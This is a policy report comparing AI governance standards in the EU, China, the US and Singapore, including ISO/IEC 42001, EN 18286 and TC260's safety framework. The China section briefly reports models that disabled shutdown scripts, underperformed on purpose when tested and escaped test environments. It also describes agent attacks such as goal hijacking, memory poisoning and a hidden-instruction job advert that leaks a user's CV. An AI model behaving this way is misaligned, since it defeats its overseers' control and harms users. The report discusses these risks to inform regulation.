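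Accreditation decisions show where companies can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but not how many have done so. British and Dutch authorities have both accredited BSI, the British standards and certification company, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). Italy's accreditation body has accredited the French company Bureau Veritas, according to the company's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

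The best-known holders are large technology companies. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations. Which parts makes a great difference. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 for four services:

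- Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use large models from Amazon and other developers
- Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant
- Amazon Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents
- Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text

AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers four services, a limit that the statement "AWS holds ISO/IEC 42001" leaves out. Amazon has many other AI systems, from warehouse robots to product recommendations. AWS obtained the certificate eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so its first auditors worked without the published rules on experience and audit time. Its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, followed the release of those rules and ended with no findings.

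### National adoptions

The text of ISO/IEC 42001 has spread faster than any other document in this comparison. National standards bodies can publish an international standard under their own number, usually unchanged, and many have done so with this one. Standards Australia (2024) announced its adoption in February 2024, two months after the international standard was published, and India followed that July. The American edition, listed in ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024)* (2024), and the Singaporean edition, Singapore Standards' *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024), are both identical adoptions. Japan established its version, JSA's *JIS Q 42001:2025* (2025), in August 2025.

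China's edition, *GB/T 45081-2024*, took effect on 28 November 2024. According to its foreword, it is equivalent to ISO/IEC 42001 apart from minimal editorial changes, such as a shorter title. It was proposed by the national committee for information technology standards rather than TC260. The drafters included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and a Chinese arm of the American company Rockwell Automation. It is a recommended standard, so Chinese companies do not have to follow it.

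Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 last but on the most binding terms. CEN approved the text without modification in March 2026. Under the foreword it added to ISO/IEC (2023), the standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, must make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards by September 2026.

All four jurisdictions in this comparison therefore have the same standard, but their governments do not necessarily agree with everything in it. Clause 4, for example, requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. The American edition includes this requirement, although the White House has told NIST to remove references to climate change from its own framework. INCITS, a private committee, adopted the standard in the United States, and no American agency had to approve the contents.

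### Is it the common core of AI governance?

There is a good case for seeing ISO/IEC 42001 as the common core. It is the only detailed text on AI governance that Washington, Brussels, Beijing and Singapore share. Each edition takes its definitions from the same international vocabulary, so companies that use it also share basic terms, which no crosswalk achieves. NIST and the AI Verify Foundation both publish mappings to it, so it can link frameworks that never refer to each other. ISO/IEC 42006 could also give auditors a single method, but adopting the management standard does not commit a country to the auditing one. China's *GB/T 45081-2024* covers only the management standard.

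Companies also like the standard. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that standards gave it structure on risk management, data security and privacy, while rigid laws like the EU AI Act struggled to keep up. Bologa calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark". For a corporate customer choosing between two suppliers, an outside audit is better evidence than a page of principles on a supplier's website.

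Many countries could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because it leaves out what they disagree about. It requires a company to commit to meeting "applicable requirements", which each country's law supplies. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* similarly points out that the standard leaves context, contracts or legislation to determine which risks are high or unacceptable. A certified chatbot company in Shanghai would test for politically sensitive output and one in Chicago might not, so their assessments could have little in common beyond the headings even if both followed the same clauses perfectly.

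Companies can also differ within one country, because each sets its own criteria. If Lanyard tolerates a 5% gap between men and women and a competitor tolerates 15%, auditors can certify both, provided each obeys the law and follows its own procedures. ISO/IEC 42006 limits this freedom by requiring auditors to check that a company has identified the controls its risks call for, so they can reject a statement of applicability that omits an obviously necessary control. They have much less basis for rejecting a lax threshold, since neither standard contains a stricter one to compare it with.

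Auditors must gather evidence about the management system, but the rules do not require them to run the AI system, measure its errors or repeat the company's tests. AI Verify goes further by including software tests. The general auditing rules also state that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit, so Lanyard's certificate would not prove that its tool complies with employment law in any of its markets.

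Governments have given the certificate little legal weight. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Colorado's 2024 AI law, since replaced, recognised both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as a basis for a legal defence. The EU has adopted the text but still published a separate quality management standard for providers of high-risk systems in July 2026. Bologa expects companies to adopt both, which large firms can afford but small vendors may struggle to. Recognition agreements, not the standard, determine whether an authority in one country has to accept a certificate from another.

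"Common core" is therefore a fair description of how organisations manage AI, but an overstatement for AI governance as a whole. On the four levels of compatibility, ISO/IEC 42001 does very well on shared terms and gives companies one set of requirements to which other frameworks can be mapped. Evidence produced under the standard may be accepted, but this is not guaranteed, and the standard creates no legal duties.

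### What a certificate is worth at the frontier

The AWS certificate is a useful test case because its scope is public and Bedrock gives customers access to some of the most capable models available. Governments worry about whether such a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and whether the developer would notice. None of the standard's 38 controls mentions dangerous capabilities, requires a particular test for them or sets a level at which a developer must stop. A developer could add its own controls for these risks, and the auditors would then check that it followed them.

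The standard has some controls that would help in a crisis, including keeping event logs, telling users about incidents and giving staff a way to report concerns. Staff reporting may be the most valuable of these at the frontier, because employees are likely to see a problem before any outsider does. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition recommends anonymous reporting, investigators with real powers and protection from reprisals. But a company can exclude controls, and the certificate identifies only the version of the statement of applicability, so a customer can't tell from the certificate alone whether AWS has adopted any particular control.

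AWS's certificate is weaker evidence about the risks of models that other developers trained. The standard's control on suppliers requires a company to ensure that the products it buys fit its own approach to responsible AI. That could lead AWS to ask a developer hard questions, but it does not show how the developer trained or tested the model. A government would have to check the developer's own certificate for that.

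Scope matters even more there. The standard lets an organisation certify only part of itself, and "top management" then means the people who run that part. If a developer certified just the division that sells its models, the auditors would not have to examine the board's decision to train a more dangerous model, and an unreleased research model might be outside the scope. ISO/IEC 42006 makes such work harder to leave out, because auditors must check that the risk assessment covers connections to work outside the scope. A lenient auditor could still accept a sentence about training, though a strict one might well insist on including it.

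Another weakness is that auditors return about once a year, and a frontier developer may release several models in between. The developer has to assess risks and impacts again when it proposes a significant change, but the auditors will usually see those assessments only after the model is on the market.

AWS's clean surveillance audit is mild evidence that the company follows its own procedures. It is weaker evidence that those procedures are demanding, because auditors can find more violations of strict rules than of vague ones. A government deciding whether to trust a foreign developer's safety test could take a certificate as reason to expect that someone was responsible for the test and kept a record of it. To judge the test's quality, the government would also need the developer's criteria and results, which the certificate does not contain.

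## Europe's own quality management standard, EN 18286

Four months after CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001, CEN and CENELEC published a second standard on how companies should manage their AI work, EN 18286, whose title includes the words "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". Since October 2026, EN 18286 has had a legal effect in the EU that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. Europe wrote its own standard although an international one already existed, which looks like clear fragmentation. How serious it is depends on why the Commission wanted a second standard and how much work a company can carry over from the first.

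EN 18286 exists because Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures that keep its products in line with the law. Article 17 lists 13 elements, including a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for testing and data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EN 18286 turns the list into requirements that a company can implement and an inspector can check. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the official abstract, which describes the standard as suitable for any sector and intended mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market.

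### From request to presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have tended to set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. A standard acquires legal effect in stages. The European Commission described these stages in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission's request specifies which legal requirements the standards should cover. The Commission made its first request on AI on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025 with one that fits the final text.

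Experts appointed by the national standards bodies then write the drafts in JTC 21. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the committee. They explain the law and can warn that a draft is likely to be rejected, but they have no vote and write none of the text. Under the normal rules, CEN and CENELEC open a finished draft to public comment, their national members hold a formal vote, and the two bodies ratify the result.

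The Commission next assesses the finished standard against a checklist. For instance, requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. Requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. EN 18286 fits this criterion badly because a quality management standard is mostly about the company. The Commission accepted the standard anyway, presumably because Article 17 itself regulates how providers organise their work.

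If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

According to the European Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. Lanyard assesses its own compliance, so no outside auditor has to approve its quality management system. If a German authority inspected Lanyard in 2028, the inspectors would presume that a system following EN 18286 satisfies all 13 elements, whereas Lanyard would have to persuade them that a system of its own design does. They could still check whether Lanyard follows the standard, and the presumption wouldn't help it answer a complaint that the rankings discriminate against women.

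Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. Legislators evidently assume that the presumption extends to quality management, since a paragraph added to Article 40 by an amendment of July 2026 refers to a presumption for both sections. Article 40's wording may explain why Smith, in the blog post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, wrote only that compliance with the draft would "hopefully" confer the presumption.

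### Why Europe did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001

Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, a European standard can refer to an ISO text or adopt it in full, and CENELEC has a similar arrangement with the IEC. The Commission says that European standards work preferably relies on international standards where they fit the law. But to become a harmonised standard, an adopted ISO text also needs a Commission request and a citation.

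The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for this role and rejected it. The published explanation is that the standard's "goals and definitions are not aligned" with the quality management system in the Act. The reply to the Ombudsman cites foundational differences in the concept of risk and the overall objective. According to Smith, the Commission's AI Office had reached a similar view by May 2024.

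ISO's management standards define risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The possibility that Lanyard launches its tool too late and loses the market to a competitor is therefore a risk in ISO's sense but not under the Act.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps an organisation manage AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives | Helps a provider meet Article 17 of the Act |
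| Who is protected | The organisation, as well as individuals and society | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights a system could harm |
| Who sets acceptable risk | The organisation, by its own criteria | The provider, but the Act determines which harms count and authorities can challenge the result |
| Link to a product | A management system whose scope the company proposes | The design, testing and monitoring of each high-risk system |
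| Legal effect under the Act | None | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

The Commission's best argument is in the row on products. Lanyard can leave an awkward system outside the scope of its ISO certificate, and can exclude controls if it gives reasons. But it cannot exempt a high-risk system from Article 17 or skip any of its 13 elements, although a small company may implement them on a smaller scale.

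The Commission's case is weaker on acceptable risk. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much less often a tool may shortlist women than equally qualified men. Its article on risk management leaves the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so Lanyard would still have to choose a threshold. But it could not use its own commercial interests to justify a lax threshold, and an authority could reject one.

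The Commission could have asked for ISO/IEC 42001 with a European supplement instead of a new standard. Europe did roughly this with medical devices, where the harmonised quality management standard is ISO 13485 plus annexes that connect it to EU law. That was easier with ISO 13485 because it was written with regulators in mind. A supplement to ISO/IEC 42001 would have had to make optional controls compulsory and tie them to individual products. The result might not have been much shorter than EN 18286, but companies would have had one document to follow instead of two.

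### What a certified company can reuse

EN 18286 includes an annex showing how it corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001, which should save certified companies some of the work of comparing the two. The annex is a guide and gives no legal protection. If Lanyard's ISO procedures cover the same subject as a clause of EN 18286 but don't meet its requirements, Lanyard still has to meet them.

BSI (2026) compared what Article 17 requires with what ISO/IEC 42001 provides, in slides for a webinar. The table applies its comparison to Lanyard.

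| Article 17 element | What Lanyard has from ISO/IEC 42001 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | Nothing specific | A plan for meeting the Act, including the conformity assessment |
| Design, verification and validation | Requirements for its processes, with controls it may have left out | Evidence about the ranking tool itself |
| Data management | Controls on data, if it selected them | Procedures it cannot opt out of |
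| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of its own management system | Information on how the tool performs at its customers' offices |
| Serious incidents | No procedure for reporting to authorities | Such a procedure |
| Contact with authorities | Nothing specific | Someone responsible for it and a record of what they send |

BSI's comparison slightly understates how ISO/IEC 42001 covers incidents, since that standard has a control on telling users about them. BSI also sells standards and certifies companies, so it benefits if customers conclude that they need both documents. Its slides describe EN 18286 as "not a replacement for 42001". Still, the gaps are plausible because they mostly involve a public authority, and an international standard for use under any legal system could hardly have described the EU's in detail.

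More of the general management work should carry over. Article 17 also covers resources, record-keeping and accountability, and a certified company already has training records, document control and a chain of responsibility. Lanyard would probably keep its policies and internal audits, and spend most of its effort on testing the product and dealing with regulators.

The two standards define many terms the same way, but not "risk", and their requirements partly correspond. They are not compatible on evidence, because a European inspector can disregard Lanyard's ISO certificate.

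### Three years of drafting

The Commission wanted the standards well before the high-risk duties began, and CEN and CENELEC were late.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards |
| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts and find serious gaps |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the original deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss a later target |
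| October 2025 | They release the draft of EN 18286 and adopt an accelerated procedure |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, and publish it the same month |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274 |

The February 2025 review suggests that the drafts needed substantial revision. About a dozen officials commented on them, and the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. A year later the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was "aware and concerned by the delay". It could have written "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act to stand in for the missing standards, but was not planning to at that point.

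Under the accelerated procedure, a draft approved at the public enquiry can go straight to publication without a formal vote. The procedure also put small groups of experts in charge of finishing the most delayed drafts. This saves months, but national bodies lose a chance to reject a text that has changed since the enquiry, and fewer people take part in the final drafting.

Two details of the chronology could mislead a compliance officer. The adoption date of 12 July comes from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, while CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* puts the approval in June. The two dates may refer to different steps, and neither has legal consequences for companies, whereas the date of citation does. On 23 July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described the standard as "providing presumption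 of conformity", almost three months before that was true.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

While the committee was drafting, the EU postponed the duties that the standards were supposed to support. Under the original Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications, on 19 November 2025 (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Its AI part became law as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026.

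The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before Lanyard's duties would have begun. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier than expected compliance burden to the "delayed preparation of standards" and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Delayed standards were therefore one stated reason for the changes.

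The Commission's proposal would have delayed the duties until after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were available, up to a final date. The regulation instead sets fixed dates, which companies can plan around. If the remaining standards are late again, though, providers will have to comply without them.

By contrast, companies can already follow EN 18286, but the duty it supports does not apply for more than a year. The delay gives Lanyard time to rebuild its procedures. It also gives Lanyard a reason to wait, because a system on the market before 2 December 2027 generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. If Lanyard sells a version before that date and does not significantly change its design, it may not need EN 18286 for years.

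The Omnibus also changed the role of standards in several ways:

- The Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the EU's product laws together.
- Small and medium-sized companies may meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked enterprises. The Commission has to issue guidelines on which parts.
- Machinery makers can use the AI Act's standards to show that the AI in their machines meets the safety requirements of machinery law, until that law has AI standards of its own, under European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026).

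These changes bring European laws closer to one another. None of them brings European law closer to ISO, NIST or Singapore.

### What EN 18286 leaves uncovered

A harmonised standard includes an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements matched there. In EN 18286, Annex ZA matches the clauses to Article 17, so a company can follow the standard fully and still have no presumption that its system is accurate, secure or fair.

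The Commission requested standards in ten areas. When CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, it was the first standard to support the Act, and these nine areas were still waiting for theirs:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- logging
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

Most of the questions an applicant would ask about Lanyard's tool fall under standards that are still unfinished, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that EN 18286 "changes everything". EN 18286 should ensure that Lanyard has a procedure for testing accuracy, but how to measure accuracy is left to another document.

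The gaps can also determine who assesses a product. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers of high-risk products can do this only if they have also applied standards, or common specifications, covering all the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter. EN 18286 covers none of them, because Article 17 is in Section 3. Until the other standards arrive, these manufacturers need an outside assessment. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, since a system that meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

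The gap is larger for general-purpose models. Article 40 allows harmonised standards for them, but the standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems, and the Commission appears to have requested no others as of October 2026. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on a voluntary Code of Practice, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do.

Suppose Lanyard builds its tool on a frontier model from another company. EN 18286 applies to Lanyard's procedures but not to the developer's. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will provide, so Lanyard should learn about the model's known weaknesses. It would have little reason to ask how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, since these hardly matter to a tool that sorts CVs. Europe's harmonised standard therefore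 adds almost nothing yet on the risks that worry governments most. A developer that sells no high-risk system can at least seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification, whatever its limits.

### The complaint about closed drafting

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman about how the AI standards are made. It argued that JTC 21 was writing rules with legal effect in private and that large technology companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It said JTC 21 should follow the same rules as the Commission's own expert groups.

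Outsiders can see very little of the drafting. Working documents stay within the standards bodies, and a code of conduct bars participants from revealing who made a given point. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not have the minutes, and that it did not know the experts' affiliations because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

Much of the dispute is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. The Commission argues that a standard joins EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts and minutes. It adds that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.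 The Commission's reading of the ruling is reasonable but does not settle the matter. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting stage.

The Commission also defended the industry's role. It argued that standards need technical expertise, much of which is held by the companies that will use them, and that AI providers could not take part at all if the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups applied. A March 2025 questionnaire found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the results are on a platform closed to the public, "independents" could include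 consultants with industry clients, and the number of experts from each group does not show how much of the drafting each group does.

There is some better evidence against the charge that big companies dominate in the case of EN 18286. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced it, and consumer and trade union bodies have experts in the discussions. But their resources are modest. The EU gives the trade union confederation ETUC about €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, of which AI is one part.

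Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made suggestions, which it is free to decline.

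The Commission considers EN 18286 to have been part of EU law since its citation in October and accepts that it must disclose such standards, although catalogues such as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still sell it as a PDF. A job applicant rejected by Lanyard's tool could therefore ask the Commission for the text and learn what procedures the company should have had. The text would not show which experts argued for weaker procedures.

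## China's rules and its part in international standards

Lanyard, the hypothetical Canadian company, can assess its own ranking tool in Europe, and China's rules on generative AI do not cover that tool. If Lanyard also built a chatbot to help people in China write CVs and prepare for interviews, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would have to accept a filing on the chatbot before the public could use it.

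### From training data to release

Three sets of binding rules apply to a chatbot offered to the public in mainland China. The oldest, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. Providers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file the type of algorithm, its use and their own assessment of it within ten working days of launch, and display the filing number. The 2023 measures on generative AI extended this duty to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and added a security assessment. Companies that use such systems only internally are exempt. The third set, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect in September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025.

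The ten-day rule lets a provider launch first and file afterwards, but for generative services such as chatbots the regulator expects the security assessment before release.

Foreign companies face limits on running online services in China, so Lanyard would probably work through a Chinese partner, which would become the responsible provider. Building on a Chinese model that the regulator has already accepted would be easier, because the partner would then only have to register the application with its provincial cyberspace office. Lanyard instead trains its own model on job adverts and career advice.

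The 2023 measures require lawful training data, respect for intellectual property and, where the law calls for it, consent to the use of personal information, but they set no numerical thresholds. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, added thresholds in a 2024 technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. Under that document, a provider must not train on a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. The provider must also pass four checks on samples.

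| Check | Smallest sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of the training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on 31 listed risks | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

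Eight of the 31 risks concern "core socialist values" and include content that undermines state power or national unity. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that need to be reliable. Developers can't pass the last check in the table by making a model refuse anything that sounds political, because the questions it should answer include ordinary ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Lanyard's chatbot therefore has to tell acceptable questions about a state-owned employer from unacceptable ones, which is probably harder than answering questions about CVs.

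In 2025 the requirements became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Lanyard could in theory ignore it because it is only recommended, but the regulator judges the file by tests like those in the standard, and a partner that had not run them would have little to submit.

The partner sends the provincial office its own assessment, the rules it gave its data labellers, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office checks the file and passes it to the national regulator, and officials can test the model themselves. The regulator then adds the service to a public list, which had 346 entries at the end of March 2025.

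The chatbot must also tell users clearly that a machine wrote its text, and any file they export must have a hidden metadata label with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. If the chatbot reads its interview tips aloud, the mandatory standard allows either a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. If a job seeker doesn't want "AI-generated" printed on a CV, the partner can leave out the visible label on request, but it must first explain the user's own duty to label, and it must keep a record for at least six months.

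After launch, the partner must remove illegal output, retrain the model to prevent it and report it to the authorities. In the EU, the provider of the same chatbot would probably have to do little more than tell users they are talking to a machine, and the American and Singaporean frameworks impose no duties.

### The safety framework, version 3.0

The filing tests cover 31 risks, but not the risk that a model deceives its testers or resists being switched off. TC260's other main text on AI, the AI Safety Governance Framework, includes those dangers. The committee released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, replacing the version from a year earlier.

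TC260 wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China and with help from the regulator's own data and technology centre, according to the regulator's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a CCTV News interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that companies do not have to follow the framework, but regulators can measure them against it.

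The aims of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* have changed less than its contents. Version 1.0 (2024) was meant to build consensus among governments, companies and international organisations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that version to a "declaration" of goals and principles. Version 2.0 added grades of risk. SESEC points out that it also reorganised the safety advice, which version 1.0 had tailored to different stakeholders, around the life cycle of an AI system. Version 3.0 responds to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions.

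TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three categories of risk from version 2.0. Inherent risks include fabricated output, biased algorithms, poisoned data and insecure chips. Application risks arise in use, and agents, robots and cyberattacks now have separate headings. Derivative risks, which are wider effects on society, include AI that escapes human control. A nine-page appendix in the Chinese text covers managing the risks of agents.

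The entries on agents describe specific attacks, such as stealing an agent's credentials, hijacking its goal, tampering with the tools it calls and planting false material in its long-term memory. If Lanyard's chatbot could also submit job applications, an advert with hidden instructions might make it send a user's CV to a fraudster. TC260 would classify this attack partly as injection and partly as goal hijacking.

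The framework covers misuse and loss of control more fully than the binding rules do:

- AI lets attackers launch complex cyberattacks with instructions in ordinary language, while defences built on fixed rules fall behind.
- An agent with a legitimate task may decide to attack another system in order to finish it.
- Users can strip the safeguards from open models, and developers cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded.
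- Developers of closed models set the safety rules alone, so outsiders can hardly audit them.

Version 2.0 also listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Version 3.0 even lists forbidden conduct in downloading and using open models, as the interviewer notes in a fuller text of the same conversation, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

The passage on models that behave in unexpected ways resembles a Western laboratory's safety report. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can predict or control. China Media Project (2024) found that the first version, two years earlier, already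 included the risk of AI trying to seize control from humans, so the concern is not simply a recent import from abroad. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reports that policymakers in China had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

China has precise thresholds for what a chatbot may say, but its testing for these risks is less developed. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outsiders verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, says in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength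 of guardrails.

### Risk by risk against NIST

The two frameworks are awkward to compare because TC260's lists risks and attaches countermeasures to each, while NIST's is organised around four activities (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to identify its own risks. Comparing them therefore means finding the NIST provision under which a company would deal with each risk on TC260's list. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile makes this easier because it lists risks.

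| Risk in version 3.0 | Nearest NIST provision | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated output | MEASURE 2.5, on valid and reliable systems; "confabulation" in the profile | Close |
| Performance that collapses in unusual conditions | MEASURE 2.5, and 2.6 on failing safely | Close |
| Injection attacks, altered models, poisoned data | MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience | Close |
| Leaks of personal information | MEASURE 2.10, on privacy | Close |
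| AI that makes hacking easier | Information security in the profile | Close |
| Agents that exceed their authority or resist shutdown | MANAGE 2.4, on switching off systems that misbehave | Partial |
| Flaws in outside components | GOVERN 6 and MANAGE 3, on third parties | Close |
| Foreign export controls that cut off chips and software | None | None |
| Output that Chinese law forbids | GOVERN 1.1, on legal requirements | In form only |

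A company could reuse most of its technical work on robustness, security, data and misuse across the NIST and TC260 frameworks. The two overlap less on agents that resist shutdown, because NIST calls for a way to switch a system off, while TC260 also considers that a model might tamper with the switch. NIST may well narrow that gap in its revision.

Export controls create a different kind of mismatch. TC260 lists the cutting off of chip and software supplies as a security risk of computing infrastructure, and attributes it to unnamed countries that use technological monopolies and export controls. A Chinese company can plan for this like any other supply risk, but American agencies are unlikely to list their own government's policy as an AI risk.

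Political content is the hardest item to map, partly because it appears within the technical inherent risks and has no entry of its own. TC260 warns that injection attacks and unsuitable training data can both lead a model to produce illegal information. A crosswalk would correctly match injection attacks with injection attacks, and both sides would test for them with similar methods. But the American tester might count it as a failure when the model explains how to make a weapon, while the Chinese tester would also count a forbidden remark about the Party. Lanyard could put the Chinese content rules under GOVERN 1.1, which covers understanding and managing legal requirements, but any country's law would fit there.

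NIST's framework has no counterpart to state filing. It asks organisations to document their decisions for themselves and the people they answer to, and there is no office to send the records to. Because the framework is for organisations that build or use AI, it also has no counterpart to the parts of TC260's text that concern the work of governments. These include improving the legal system and running regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new products under supervision.

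There appears to be no official crosswalk between the Chinese framework and those of NIST, Singapore or the EU. Neither NIST's public list of crosswalks nor Singapore's published mappings include one. ISO/IEC 42001, which China has adopted, provides an indirect link, but it covers how a company manages its AI work and none of TC260's risk categories.

Independent comparisons mostly agree about the overlap but differ on how much it matters. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open models and loss of control, alongside the Party's unwavering focus on "information content". The University of Turku comparison identifies labels on AI-generated content as the clearest convergence between China, the EU and proposals in American states, but notes that scope and execution vary widely. It also warns that China's practice of writing a separate rule for each type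 of application can leave gaps when a new application appears before its rule. Agents are an example, since the first Chinese policy specifically on them dates from May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, after years of regulation focused on model filing, content and data.

### What China leads at ISO and IEC

China plays a larger part in international standards than its separate rules might suggest. On 24 November 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees Chinese standards, announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 general standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. A week later, People's Daily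 Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), an article on whether anyone abroad uses these standards, reported that China has nearly 400 registered experts in the AI work of ISO and IEC.

All these numbers come from the regulator, and several should be read with care. The standards whose development China "led" may include unpublished ones. *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026), a Chinese report from the same press conference, also uses a word for research and development and doesn't give the number of finished standards. An ISO or IEC standard usually takes years to go from proposal through drafts to publication, and the officials' examples are at different stages.

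| Stage | Examples that Chinese officials give |
|---|---|
| Published | A process framework for data quality; data and functional requirements for digital models of cities; the first part of a series on predictive maintenance; two guides to smart water management |
| Final draft | Several standards on computers that recognise emotions |
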